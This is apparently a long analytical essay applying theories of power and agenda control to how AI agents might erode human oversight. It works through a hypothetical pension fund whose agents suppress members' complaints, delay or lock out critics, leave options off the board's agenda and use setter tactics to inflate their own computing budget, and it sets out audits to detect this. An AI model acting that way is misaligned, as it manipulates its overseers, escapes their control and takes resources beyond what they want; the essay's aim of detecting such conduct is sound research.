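SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the EU Court of Justice case *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.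 It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

A data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to Luxembourg. The Wiesbaden court was worried about a gap in the law. If the lender alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also observed that a bank may refuse a consumer loan for other reasons despite a good score, but that a score that is too low leads to refusal in almost every case.

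On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, reasoning that a narrower reading would let companies avoid the article by dividing the work between them. It did not ban credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that court to determine whether the provision was a valid exception.

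The lender in this case had formal authority over the loan, but the Court looked at what determined the outcome. Dahl's approach is similar, but the legal test requires less. "Almost every case" gives only half of his measure, the probability of refusal after a low score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 per cent of applicants with low scores and 20 per cent of those with high scores. The difference is 0.75, which looks like a lot of power. But if loan officers reading the low scorers' payslips and bank statements would have refused 90 per cent of them anyway, the score changed the result for only 5 in 100. The bank could still be drawing strongly on the score, because the Court's test, unlike Dahl's, does not depend on what the bank would have done without the score.

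The legal test also does not require a conflict, as Dahl's second condition does. A bank that relies on a score usually wants what the score offers, fewer bad loans. The bank also chose to buy scores, can set its own cut-off and could stop using them, so it may be fully in charge of its general lending policy even if it defers to the score on every application. Judges have good reasons to ask for less evidence than Dahl did. They had to decide who owes OQ an explanation, and a person refused a loan cannot run an experiment on the bank.

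Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the reasoning later the same month. The public employment service had developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, and its counsellors were to make the final classification. The court sent the case back for findings on how far the computed result determined the counsellors' decisions, rather than treating their involvement as settling the matter. That is also the right question for a decision test, though a court would struggle to answer it using only cases in which the counsellor and the system agreed.

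The Court of Justice returned to credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, an authority or court must see the information and weigh the interests. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is the kind of counterfactual Dahl cared about, but it does not show how much the score affected the company's decision.

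Lawmakers have since moved to loosen or restate Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, rewriting the article to list when companies may make fully automated decisions instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. It needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council to become law. It kept the category of decisions based solely on automated processing, so the reading in *SCHUFA* would probably survive. Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, replaced the article in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which makes the quality of the human's part an explicit legal question.

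### Reading an override rate

The share of requests a reviewer refuses does not show whether her involvement was meaningful. Suppose 3 per cent of an agent's requests are bad. A reviewer who examines every request and refuses only the bad ones has a refusal rate of 3 per cent. A reviewer who reads nothing and clicks "no" at random 3 times in 100 has the same rate, but lets through 97 per cent of the bad requests. A third reviewer might refuse nothing because the agent no longer asks for what she would turn down, as may have happened with Mayor Lee's commission in New Haven.

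An observer who knows only that users approve 97 per cent of prompts therefore can't tell who decides. A higher refusal rate wouldn't settle it either, since people can refuse often but refuse the wrong requests, or refuse only what the agent can easily do another way.

Override rates become informative when an observer can see whether they change as something else changes. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers is evidence that attention faded. The difference between override rates for commands and plans suggests where users still insist on their own view. At the pension fund, an outsider could plant a few unsuitable investments among the proposals, with the payments blocked, and compare how often the board refuses them with its usual 1 per cent. If the board refused nearly all of them, that would show it can recognise a bad proposal and is willing to refuse it. The outsider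 would still have to check whether the agents obeyed the refusals and what they had left out of the proposals.

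## Issues kept from decision in Baltimore and Gary

Suppose that when members of the pension fund dispute a payment, only the agent that calculated it replies. Many members want a person to review these disputes, but the agents that read their letters have never put this on the board's agenda, so the board has never voted on it. The decision test cannot be used here because there is no decision to examine. The agenda test therefore has to start earlier, with grievances and options that never became proposals.

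Bachrach and Baratz argued in 1962 that people exercise power when they confine decisions to "safe" issues that cannot seriously hurt them. A council might vote openly every month on parks and parking, with a different side winning each time, while nobody dares to mention the condition of rented housing. Someone who studied only the votes would see healthy competition. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called this practice nondecision-making and distinguished it from deciding not to act. A council that debates a housing law and postpones it has made a decision, which an observer can find in the minutes.

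Bachrach and Baratz took the idea of a "mobilisation of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who held that every political organisation makes some conflicts easy to pursue and others hard. This bias lies in the values, rules and procedures that regularly favour some people's issues over others'. Bachrach and Baratz found an example in Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town called Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because rural values prevailed, the town settled every issue by unanimous vote, and few of its leaders were professionals. The leaders upheld the town's customs, perhaps without thinking about the schools at all, and never made a decision about the grievances.

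### Four ways to stop a challenge

In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz described four forms of nondecision. The crudest is force, such as beating people who try to organise. The second is to threaten challengers with a penalty, such as losing a job, or to co-opt them with a benefit, such as a seat on a committee. Opponents of change can also appeal to an existing rule or value, perhaps by sending a demand away for endless study or calling it unpatriotic. Finally, they can change the rules to make the next challenge harder to bring. These methods can stop a demand before anyone voices it or before it reaches the people who decide, or ruin it later while officials are carrying out the decision.

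The book reports on the anti-poverty programme in Baltimore, where long-suppressed tensions surfaced during the research and led to a major race riot. Bachrach and Baratz classed several acts of the city's white leaders as nondecisions, including conservative appointments to municipal boards, liberal majorities on municipal task forces, and even the main business association's warm support for racial integration. In their view, this support helped keep middle-class and militant black residents divided, which further weakened the militants' political influence.

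Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, picked out these examples to show that the concept had become too loose to be useful. *Power and Poverty* defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts an open or hidden challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarked that a decision-maker seems to make a nondecision, under this definition, every time he wins.

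He is right about the definition. The examples are easier to defend, since a conservative board can turn a demand away and a liberal task force can keep the demand's supporters busy without giving them any authority. But to show that either happened, a researcher has to name a demand and trace it to the board or task force that stopped it. It also helps to reserve "nondecision" for challenges that end before anyone with the authority to settle them takes them up. Under that rule, when a mayor openly defeats a proposal in the council, the defeat counts as a decision rather than a nondecision.

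Bachrach and Baratz had suggested in 1963 that suppression would be easiest to see once a submerged issue breaks through, as the demands of black Southerners had by then. The people who benefit from the existing rules probably then have to use them openly and on purpose, and an observer can watch them do it. In quieter times the same rules may keep issues from being decided without anyone deliberately using them.

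### Why Gary waited thirteen years

Matthew Crenson applied the idea to air pollution in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He could assume that people in dirty cities had a grievance, since hardly anyone likes breathing polluted air. He wanted to know why some cities took up the problem long before others. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had similarly dirty air. East Chicago adopted a pollution control ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

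Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel. Neither the city nor the company's huge Gary Works existed before 1906. East Chicago had several steel firms, none of which dominated it in the same way. On Crenson's account, U.S. Steel could delay the issue of air pollution by doing almost nothing. People in Gary knew the city needed the company and expected it to resist, so for years they did not press the matter. Campaigners remembered executives who sympathetically agreed that the air was terrible and then took no action for or against, whereas an open refusal would have given the campaigners something to fight. When officials finally drafted an ordinance, they considered how the company was likely to react.

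Two cities differ in many ways, so Crenson also compared 51 American cities using interviews with local leaders. Pollution was less likely to have become an issue where industry was reputed to be powerful, even after he allowed for how dirty the air was. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, found the comparison ingenious but complained that it reduced the cities to little more than statistical artefacts. The complaint is fair, since a correlation across 51 cities cannot show what anyone in Gary was afraid of. The account of Gary describes a plausible process by which industry's reputation could keep pollution from becoming an issue, and the larger sample makes it less likely that Gary was an exception.

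Crenson measured industry's power partly by its reputation, the kind of evidence Dahl had criticised in Hunter's study of Atlanta. Hunter had treated a reputation for power as a sign that someone made the decisions. The criticism has less force against Crenson, who was trying to explain why people stayed silent, because a reputation for power can silence people whether or not it is accurate.

People in Gary may also have kept quiet because they wanted jobs more than clean air. Baldwin raises this possibility against Lukes, who used Crenson's study to argue about people's real interests. If pollution controls would have made steel too expensive to produce in Gary, a steelworker could reasonably have put up with the smoke. If the company could have afforded the controls but would have cut jobs to punish the city, the steelworker was responding to a threat. He would have kept quiet in either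 case, so a researcher needs to know what the controls would have cost and what the company would have done.

### The objection that non-events have no end

Nelson Polsby, a former student of Dahl's, pointed out that for every event in a city there are countless things that do not happen. Gary did not ban cars or build an opera house before 1962 either, and nobody thinks U.S. Steel was responsible. A researcher who studies non-events has to choose among them, and the choice may reflect only what the researcher thinks the city ought to have done. Richard Merelman objected in 1968 that if critics of pluralism can treat any quiet city as one where an elite has suppressed conflict, no evidence can count against them.

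Wolfinger also objected on practical grounds that the data this research needs are hard or impossible to obtain, and that even the data researchers can collect give no sound basis for judging who has power. Bachrach and Baratz themselves acknowledged that interviews are unreliable here, because the people involved may be unaware of what happened, want to hide it or be too preoccupied with their defeat. Wolfinger also complained that the two men had surveyed a sample of Baltimore residents but barely mentioned the findings. He claimed that nobody had yet done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, though Crenson's book came out in the same year as his article.

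Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of this in 1963. They agreed that nobody can see a nondecision, but argued that an observer can see a submerged issue and the customs that suppress it, and can study how those customs affect it. In the preface to *Power and Poverty*, they conceded that the criticism of their evidence was basically sound, and they answered it in the book by requiring a grievance, whether open or hidden. If nobody in Gary had minded the smoke, there would have been no nondecision to find. This requirement makes claims of suppression refutable and shortens Polsby's endless list, since few people were upset about the missing opera house. But researchers who follow it will overlook anyone whom the powerful have taught not to mind, so the preference test is needed for those cases.

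Frederick Frey, who had reviewed Wolfinger's article for the journal, published a long reply, *Comment*, which he did not intend as a further contribution to the quarrel between elitists and pluralists. He proposed looking for suppressed issues where people have very unequal shares of something they say they value, and those with the smaller shares make no visible attempt to change this. Both conditions are fairly easy to check, but they do not prove that anyone suppressed anything. The economist Mancur Olson had given a different reason for silence in 1965. Each person in a large group may sensibly leave protesting to others, because one more protester hardly affects the result. A city of such people would stay quiet even if nobody would have punished them for speaking.

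Comparing similar places, as Crenson did with Gary and East Chicago, helps with this problem. East Chicago's residents had the same reason to leave the work to others, yet their city acted thirteen years earlier, so Olson's argument alone cannot explain Gary's delay.

These replies deal with Polsby's objection better than with Wolfinger's. They reduce the number of non-events worth studying, but a researcher who has found a grievance that never became an issue still has to show who or what stopped it. Wolfinger's *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* notes that he and Frey agreed that Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures were unsatisfactory and that researchers could usefully study how policy forms one issue at a time.

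To find out what kept an issue from being decided, a researcher has to know why people kept quiet, and they may have had several reasons. Bachrach and Baratz illustrated the problem with an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The sentry had power over the man if he stopped for fear of being shot, but not if he was a trained soldier who believed in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one too. They then imagined a Southern town that accepts a court order to desegregate. Some officials fear jail, some residents think the order reasonable or at least lawful, some follow neighbours they respect, and others conform with little idea that anything has changed. Only the frightened officials are responding to power as Bachrach and Baratz defined it, which requires a conflict, compliance and fear of a penalty. They rejected the objection that sorting out such motives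 requires mind-reading, because courts routinely infer intentions from conduct.

Board members at the pension fund could also stay silent for different reasons. One might say nothing because the agents delayed her other requests the last time she objected. Another might find the agents' reasons convincing, and a third might be following the chairman. An observer who counted all three as victims of the agents' power would be wrong about at least one of them.

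### When each side expects a veto

In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the rule of anticipated reactions. People often change what they ask for, or say nothing, because of what they expect someone else to do. Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills that most members will like. Congress passes all of them, but this isn't evidence that the president has power over Congress.

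Anticipation can work in either direction, even within one town. While Springdale's school administrators were keeping quiet, its village board was giving way to pressure. Wolfinger points out that when people collected enough support for a measure, the board adopted it to keep them from putting up rival candidates at the next election. He also cites a study of Seattle by Delbert Miller, who used Hunter's method and concluded that big businessmen ran the city. Most of these businessmen favoured an unsuccessful proposal for a law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to support it in public. Miller might have judged them powerless if he had asked only who kept quiet.

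The pension fund might lend a modest sum to property developers and then go ten years without anyone proposing to lend more or less. In one version, several board members want the money back but say nothing, because the agents answered the last such suggestion with 90 pages of objections and then took months over everything else those members asked for. In the other, the agents would triple the loans if they could, but they never propose it because they expect the board to refuse. The minutes are identical, but the agents have power over the board in the first version and the board has power over the agents in the second. Both versions could also be true at once, in which case the loans would stay the same because each side expected the other to block any change.

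Jack Nagel's idea that power lies in the effect of one party's preferences on what another does helps tell the two cases apart. If the board members are holding back because of the agents, they should speak up once the agents come to favour smaller loans. If the agents are holding back because of the board, they should propose larger loans once the board comes to favour them. Friedrich and Nagel were not writing about AI, but the idea suggests two experiments at the fund. An observer could offer each board member an outside clerk to draft proposals in confidence and present them anonymously. A sudden run of proposals to call in the loans would suggest that fear of the agents had kept the members quiet. The observer could also tell a copy of the agents that the board now likes property, and see whether they recommend bigger loans.

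People can also be wrong about what others will do. Bachrach and Baratz suggested a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for someone who gives in to a wish the other party never had, or a threat they never meant to carry out. Perhaps the agents do not mind whether the fund lends to developers, and the 90 pages were just their usual thoroughness. The board members would then have stayed silent whatever the agents wanted. On Nagel's view the agents have no power over them here, yet the board still has authority over the loans in name only. Unlike the threat in Gary, this problem might disappear if somebody corrected the board members' misunderstanding.

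A board that rarely refuses anything may be strong or weak. Bachrach and Baratz saw using a penalty as an admission that the threat of it had failed. Their example was President Truman, who dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 after failing to make him accept the government's policy on ending the Korean War. By this reasoning, a board whose agents never give it reason to refuse is more powerful than one that has to overrule them every week. But Bachrach and Baratz also observed that threats lose credibility if nobody ever carries them out. The observer could therefore check whether the agents' proposals move further from the board's known wishes the longer it goes without a veto. If they do, the veto may be losing its effect.

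### Following a complaint through the fund

Bachrach and Baratz's four forms of nondecision, proposed for human politics, can also be used as a checklist for AI agents. Agents could lock a critic out of the fund's systems, the closest equivalent of force. They could delay her other requests, or offer her a place on a consultation panel that never reports. They could rule her complaint outside the scope of the procedure, or recommend a new rule that complaints need 500 signatures. None of these acts would appear in the minutes as a defeat for anyone.

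The observer should start with what the members want. The agents' log of complaints leaves out everyone who gave up before writing. A confidential survey run by someone else can find these people, and the observer can then follow their grievance from the survey to the board. Suppose the fund randomly divides its members between two complaints offices, one staffed by agents and one by human clerks. In each half, 200 members say in the survey that they want a person to review disputed payments. The table gives invented figures for what happens to this grievance.

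| Stage | Agents handle complaints | Human clerks handle complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Members who hold the grievance | 200 | 200 |
| Members who complain | 40 | 80 |
| Complaints dropped | 24 | 30 |
| Complaints redefined as something else | 14 | 18 |
| Complaints that reach the board as written | 2 | 32 |

The office redefines a complaint if, for example, a member asks for a human reviewer and the office records a request for the payment formula. The observer needs the original letters as well as the summaries to notice this. The agents pass on 5 per cent of the complaints they receive, and the clerks pass on 40 per cent. This explains only part of the difference in how many complaints reach the board. If the agents had also passed on 40 per cent, 16 of their 40 complaints would have reached the board, half as many as reached it through the clerks. The rest of the difference arises because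 fewer members complained to the agents. Those who did not complain may have expected the agents to ignore them or found the agents' form harder to use. The observer would have to ask them, and should do so in confidence.

The agents might be equally strict about complaints in which they have no stake. The observer can check this with a second grievance, such as the small print in the fund's annual letter. If the agents pass 40 per cent of those complaints to the board, they appear to be suppressing the first grievance to protect their own decisions. If they also pass on only 5 per cent of those, they may just be bad at handling complaints. Debnam criticised Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate covert control, in which someone deliberately suppresses an issue, from a bias in the rules that nobody need have intended. The remedy depends on which is at work. If the form simply lacks a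 box for requesting a human reviewer, adding one should bring more of the requests to the board. If the agents then start rejecting those requests for a new reason, the missing box was not the main obstacle.

The observer should also follow the complaints that do reach the board. If the agents turn these complaints into proposals for the board to vote on, they can choose which remedies it considers. And if the board votes for human reviewers but the agents send them only the disputes that nobody cares about, the members still lack what they asked for.

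## AI control of the options humans vote on

The pension fund's AI agents might turn the members' complaints into three proposals, none of which would have a person review disputed payments. The issue would reach the board, and the board could debate and vote freely, but the members would not get a human reviewer because the agents had kept that option off the ballot.

In April 2026 the American research institute RAND published *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, in which Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure losses of this kind. To detect when people are losing control, they use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group combines its members' conflicting preferences into one decision. The theory can also help people who want to control AI together. For that purpose, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI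 system as a rule that turns people's preferences into outcomes and tests the rule against standard criteria.

### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They also name three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in deciding roles. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems deciding power, which changes who belongs to the decisive coalitions. Under AI agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

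Suppose the pension fund has an investment committee of five people who decide by majority. Any three of them can settle a choice, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions. If the fund adds two agents as voting members, a majority becomes four out of seven, and the number of minimal decisive coalitions rises to 35. Only five of these are all human, while 20 include one agent and 10 include both.

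| Who votes | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | All-human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 humans | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 humans and 2 agents | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 humans and 2 agents | 4 | 35 | 5 |

An observer needs more than one of these figures. If two agents replace two of the five people, the committee still has ten minimal coalitions of three, so the observer can detect the change only by checking who is in them. If two people leave and nobody replaces them, every coalition is still human, so checking composition alone would miss that fewer people vote.

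The fall from ten out of ten to five out of 35 makes the agents look stronger than they are. Each of the 35 coalitions includes at least two humans, so the agents cannot pass anything alone. They can change the result only when the people split three to two, which happens in 20 of the 32 ways five people can vote yes or no. If both agents vote the same way, they decide all 20. In the other 12, at least four people agree and win whatever the agents do. Admitting the agents would therefore take little control from people who usually agree but a lot from people who usually split three to two, even though the coalition count is the same for both groups.

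According to Moon and Boudreaux, the erosion has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. But the number of coalitions alone does not show who is in charge. If five people must agree unanimously to adopt anything, the only minimal coalition that can adopt it is all five of them. The end state is a loss of human control only if the remaining coalition consists of AI systems or depends on them.

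### Changing the result without a vote

Now suppose the two agents have no votes but prepare the committee's papers. The committee has to put 20 million into government bonds, property or a toll road. All five members like bonds best, property second and the road least. Bonds win by five votes to none if all three options are on the ballot, but property wins by the same margin if the agents leave bonds out. The agents have then changed the result, but the committee still has ten minimal decisive coalitions of three people each, so a count based on votes does not change.

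If the members disagree in a certain way, the agents can control the result without leaving out any option. Suppose two members rank bonds first, then property, then the road. Two others rank property first, then the road, then bonds. The fifth ranks the road first, then bonds, then property. Bonds now beat property by three votes to two, property beats the road by four to one, and the road beats bonds by three to two. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, provided that members vote for the option they prefer each time. The agents can therefore get any of the three results by choosing which option to hold back for the second vote.

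One could correct the count by including the power to put an option on the ballot. If only the agents can do that, three human votes are no longer enough to choose bonds. Each of the ten coalitions would then need the agents as well as three people, so none would be all human. But an observer can't tell from the voting rules whether to count this way. The rules may allow any member to add an option, although nobody has done so for years because drafting one takes a month. Whether the agents belong in the coalitions depends on what would happen if a member tried to add one.

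The same difficulty affects one of RAND's recommendations. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas, such as democratic government and military applications. If regulators counted only votes, the investment committee would meet even the strictest requirement, because every coalition is entirely human. Regulators would also need a rule about proposals, perhaps giving each member the right to have human staff draft an alternative.

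### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much someone can gain by choosing the only proposal on the ballot. Their model covers American towns where officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. They called the proposer the agenda setter. If the voters say no, spending falls back to a level known as the reversion point, which the law usually fixes in advance. The setter in their model wants to spend as much as possible, but may have good motives. A school superintendent, for example, may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools.

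Suppose the pension fund's board wants to spend 40 million a year on computing and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. The agents try to get the largest budget they can. If rejecting their proposal would leave the fund with no computing budget, the board would be 40 million short, so it will accept a budget up to 40 million too high. The agents propose 80 million and the board approves it. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes; if the board did not, the agents could propose 79 million.) If a rejection would leave 30 million, the board would be only 10 million short and would accept no more than 50 million. If the board can amend the proposal, it changes the figure to 40 million.

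For any reversion point *r* between 0 and 40, the agents can get 80 − *r*. At 40 they have no advantage. Above 40 the board would like to spend less, but the agents never propose a cut, so the reversion point remains in force. A rule that last year's budget continues after a rejection is therefore dangerous if that budget was too high, because agents that have already won 80 million could keep it by proposing nothing.

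Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off if the setter may spend some money without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". A board that can veto the whole computing budget ends up paying 80 million, while a board with no say over the first 30 million pays 50 million, so the board with more formal authority gets less of what it wants.

They applied the same reasoning to proposals in Congress to make federal agencies justify their budgets from zero every five years. If Congress was unwilling to let a service lapse and too busy to examine it closely, starting from zero might strengthen the agency. A pension board that told its agents to justify all spending from scratch might strengthen them in the same way, unless it could write its own budget.

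The agents in this model never lose a vote because they know what the board will accept and ask for exactly that. The minutes show 100 per cent approval and spending at twice the level the board wanted. If the board refused, the agents would get nothing, so by Dahl's measure the board has complete power over whether the proposal takes effect. It can use its veto to stop the agents from taking 90 million, but not to get a budget of 40 million that nobody has proposed.

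In another of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one. If it is bad enough, they approve a bridge so expensive that they would all prefer a cheaper one. The department needs only one majority, so it can aim for the one that will pay the most. The voter whose limit matters depends on the state of the old bridge and is not always the voter whose preferences are in the middle. Coalition counts don't capture this because they treat all possible majorities alike.

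A change in Oregon's school budget law provided a test of the agenda-setter model. State law let each district raise a certain amount without a vote, based on its spending in 1916, and in many districts this amount was zero. From 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" raised this reversion point to at least the previous year's spending, without adjusting for inflation. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that the change sharply limited school officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion point. Two of the three researchers had built the model they were testing, but they had not chosen the change in the law. The finding is good evidence that reversion points matter when school officials set the agenda, but it doesn't show whether AI agents would exploit them in the same way.

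Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, warned that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". He wrote that predicting the result of agenda control requires specifying what the setters want, what the voters want, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and who knows what. When the setters are AI agents, we often don't know what they want. They may not prefer large budgets. If they consistently worked towards a budget of 60 million, they would propose 60 million when the reversion point was 0 and 50 million when it was 30 million. If their makers had trained them to serve the board, they would propose 40 million each time, and the board would again approve every proposal.

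An observer could distinguish these cases by changing the reversion point. Suppose the board announces that a rejected budget will now fall back to 30 million instead of zero. Agents that want as much as possible would reduce their proposal from 80 million to 50 million, while agents that serve the board would keep proposing 40 million. But agents that wanted 45 million would also propose the same amount both times, so the observer needs to know the board's own figure too, preferably from before it saw the agents' proposal.

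### Coming back with another proposal

Romer and Rosenthal analysed a single vote, but agents can make a new proposal the next day. Suppose a fund divides 100 million each year among three groups of pensioners, which get 30 million each, and the agents' computing budget, which gets 10 million. Each group is represented by one board member, who votes for any change that gives that group more. Whatever passes becomes the new reversion point.

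| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Agents' budget | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | |
| First proposal | 31 | 31 | 0 | 38 | 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 32 | 0 | 1 | 67 | 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | 2 and 3 |

In three votes the pensioners lose 87 of their 90 million, and each time two of the three members gain by voting yes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that looking ahead may not save the members, even though it would show them the danger in the first proposal. In the paper's model, the voters are sophisticated and the setter cannot commit to future proposals, yet she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial reversion point. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

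The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which holds when a proposal can be varied in many ways, as in dividing money among groups. It fails for the board's computing budget, which is a single number. Once the budget exceeds what a majority wants, that majority will not vote to raise it again. Boards that let agents bundle many items into one proposal are therefore more exposed to this kind of control than boards that vote on each figure separately.

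Real boards may not know the agents' goals. Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which voters are uncertain about the setter's preferences and know more about the status quo than about the proposed change. His model includes credible endorsements and a cost of getting a proposal onto the ballot. An endorsement can help a busy board that knows the endorser's interests. If an actuary with a reputation for cutting costs supports a large computing budget, the board learns more than it would from the agents' own briefing. A proposal that is costly to submit is also informative, because few people would pay to propose a change that hardly mattered to them. AI agents can draft proposals for almost nothing, so the board would lose this information.

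### Experiments with AI-filtered choices

These models take the voters' preferences as given, but an AI system can also influence how people judge the options. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each participant analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin toss determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

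The participants did not know about the coin toss and went along with the agent 86 per cent of the time. Since the coin was fair, Dahl's measure gives the agent's leaning a power of 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 over each choice. A coin toss also set the agent's leaning on the final recommendation, but its effect was only about 17 percentage points, which could have been chance in a trial of this size. The four earlier leanings alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory comparison suggests that the agents influenced the conclusion mainly through the analysis that led up to it, so an observer who watched only the final vote would miss most of their influence.

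Asking the participants would have revealed little about the agent's influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Both options were defensible, so the participants had not necessarily made a mistake. They might have resisted more on a project of their own, and the trial tested recommendations rather than omissions.

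Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, found that people benefited when an AI removed some of their options. In their experiment, 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent narrowed down the possible actions, and the player chose from the rest. An algorithm adjusted how much freedom the players had. Players with this system did about 30 per cent better than players on their own, and over 2 per cent better than the AI agent playing alone. But the players and the AI shared a measure of success, which would not be true of a board trying to keep costs low and AI agents trying to get more computing power.

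Filtering can also change people's choices without serving anyone's interests. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a generic AI agent that chose for people picked less distinctive options than they did. In the paper's second study, the difference was about 2.2 standard deviations, which is very large, though the effect also depended on how the designers had the agents choose. A pension fund that used agents like these might see only the investments most other funds make. A missing option is therefore weak evidence that the agents stood to gain from leaving it out.

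*Atria Dawn* (2026) recorded separately who proposed and who selected each option in ordinary AI-assisted work. Humans made the final choice in 85.5 per cent of decisions about methods and parameters, and AI in 9.2 per cent. But in 55.4 per cent of all these decisions, the human chose an option that AI had proposed, which is about two-thirds of the decisions humans made. Humans selected the goals 93.4 per cent of the time. Even among the 151 tasks that participants could not have done without AI, humans selected the final goal in 144.

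*Atria Dawn* correctly concludes that relying on AI does not mean leaving the final decisions to it. This is not very reassuring about control, since the pension fund's board also makes every final choice when it pays 80 million for computing. It is more encouraging that AI proposed only 16.9 per cent of the goals, because people who set their own goals can judge the methods AI proposes against them. An observer would still want to know whether they ever rejected all the methods offered and asked for others.

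People affected by a decision may not care much whether AI has filtered the options first. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes an experiment in which job seekers chose between hiring processes. Compared with letting AI decide alone, having a human make the decision raised the probability of choosing a process by 28.7 percentage points when AI made suggestions first, and by 25.7 points when AI screened applicants first. If AI screens out an applicant, the human may never see the application. An employer could therefore satisfy most applicants' wish for a human decision while leaving many of the rejections to AI.

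### What an agency audit would have to record

In a June 2026 RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He suggests tracking changes in how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how wide the AI's decision-making authority is. He also calls agenda control "practically invisible", because people do not know about the options the AI has left out.

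The three trends would show some kinds of erosion but could easily fail to show agenda control. The override rate is zero whether the agents propose the 40 million the board wants or the 80 million it will tolerate. The board could have a month to compare property with the toll road without ever hearing about bonds. The agents would need authority over only one task, writing the agenda. Auditing agenda control requires finding out what the humans would have chosen from a different list.

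The auditor could start with the agents' records of the options they considered and dropped. These would not include options the agents never thought of, so the auditor should also ask outside analysts to list options without seeing the agents' list. Boudreaux similarly writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

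The auditor could then restore some of the missing options. Suppose the board has 100 investment decisions to make. For each one, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to add the best option that the analysts found and the agents left out. If the auditor adds an option in 50 cases and the board picks it in 20, the agents' lists were changing about 40 per cent of the board's decisions. Because the analysts would also be setting the agenda, the auditor should describe all the options in the same format and not tell the board which ones were added.

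Even a 40 per cent effect would not prove that the agents were serving themselves. As with the members' complaints, the auditor would also have to check whether, among the options the analysts rated highly, the agents more often drop those that would shrink their own computing budget.

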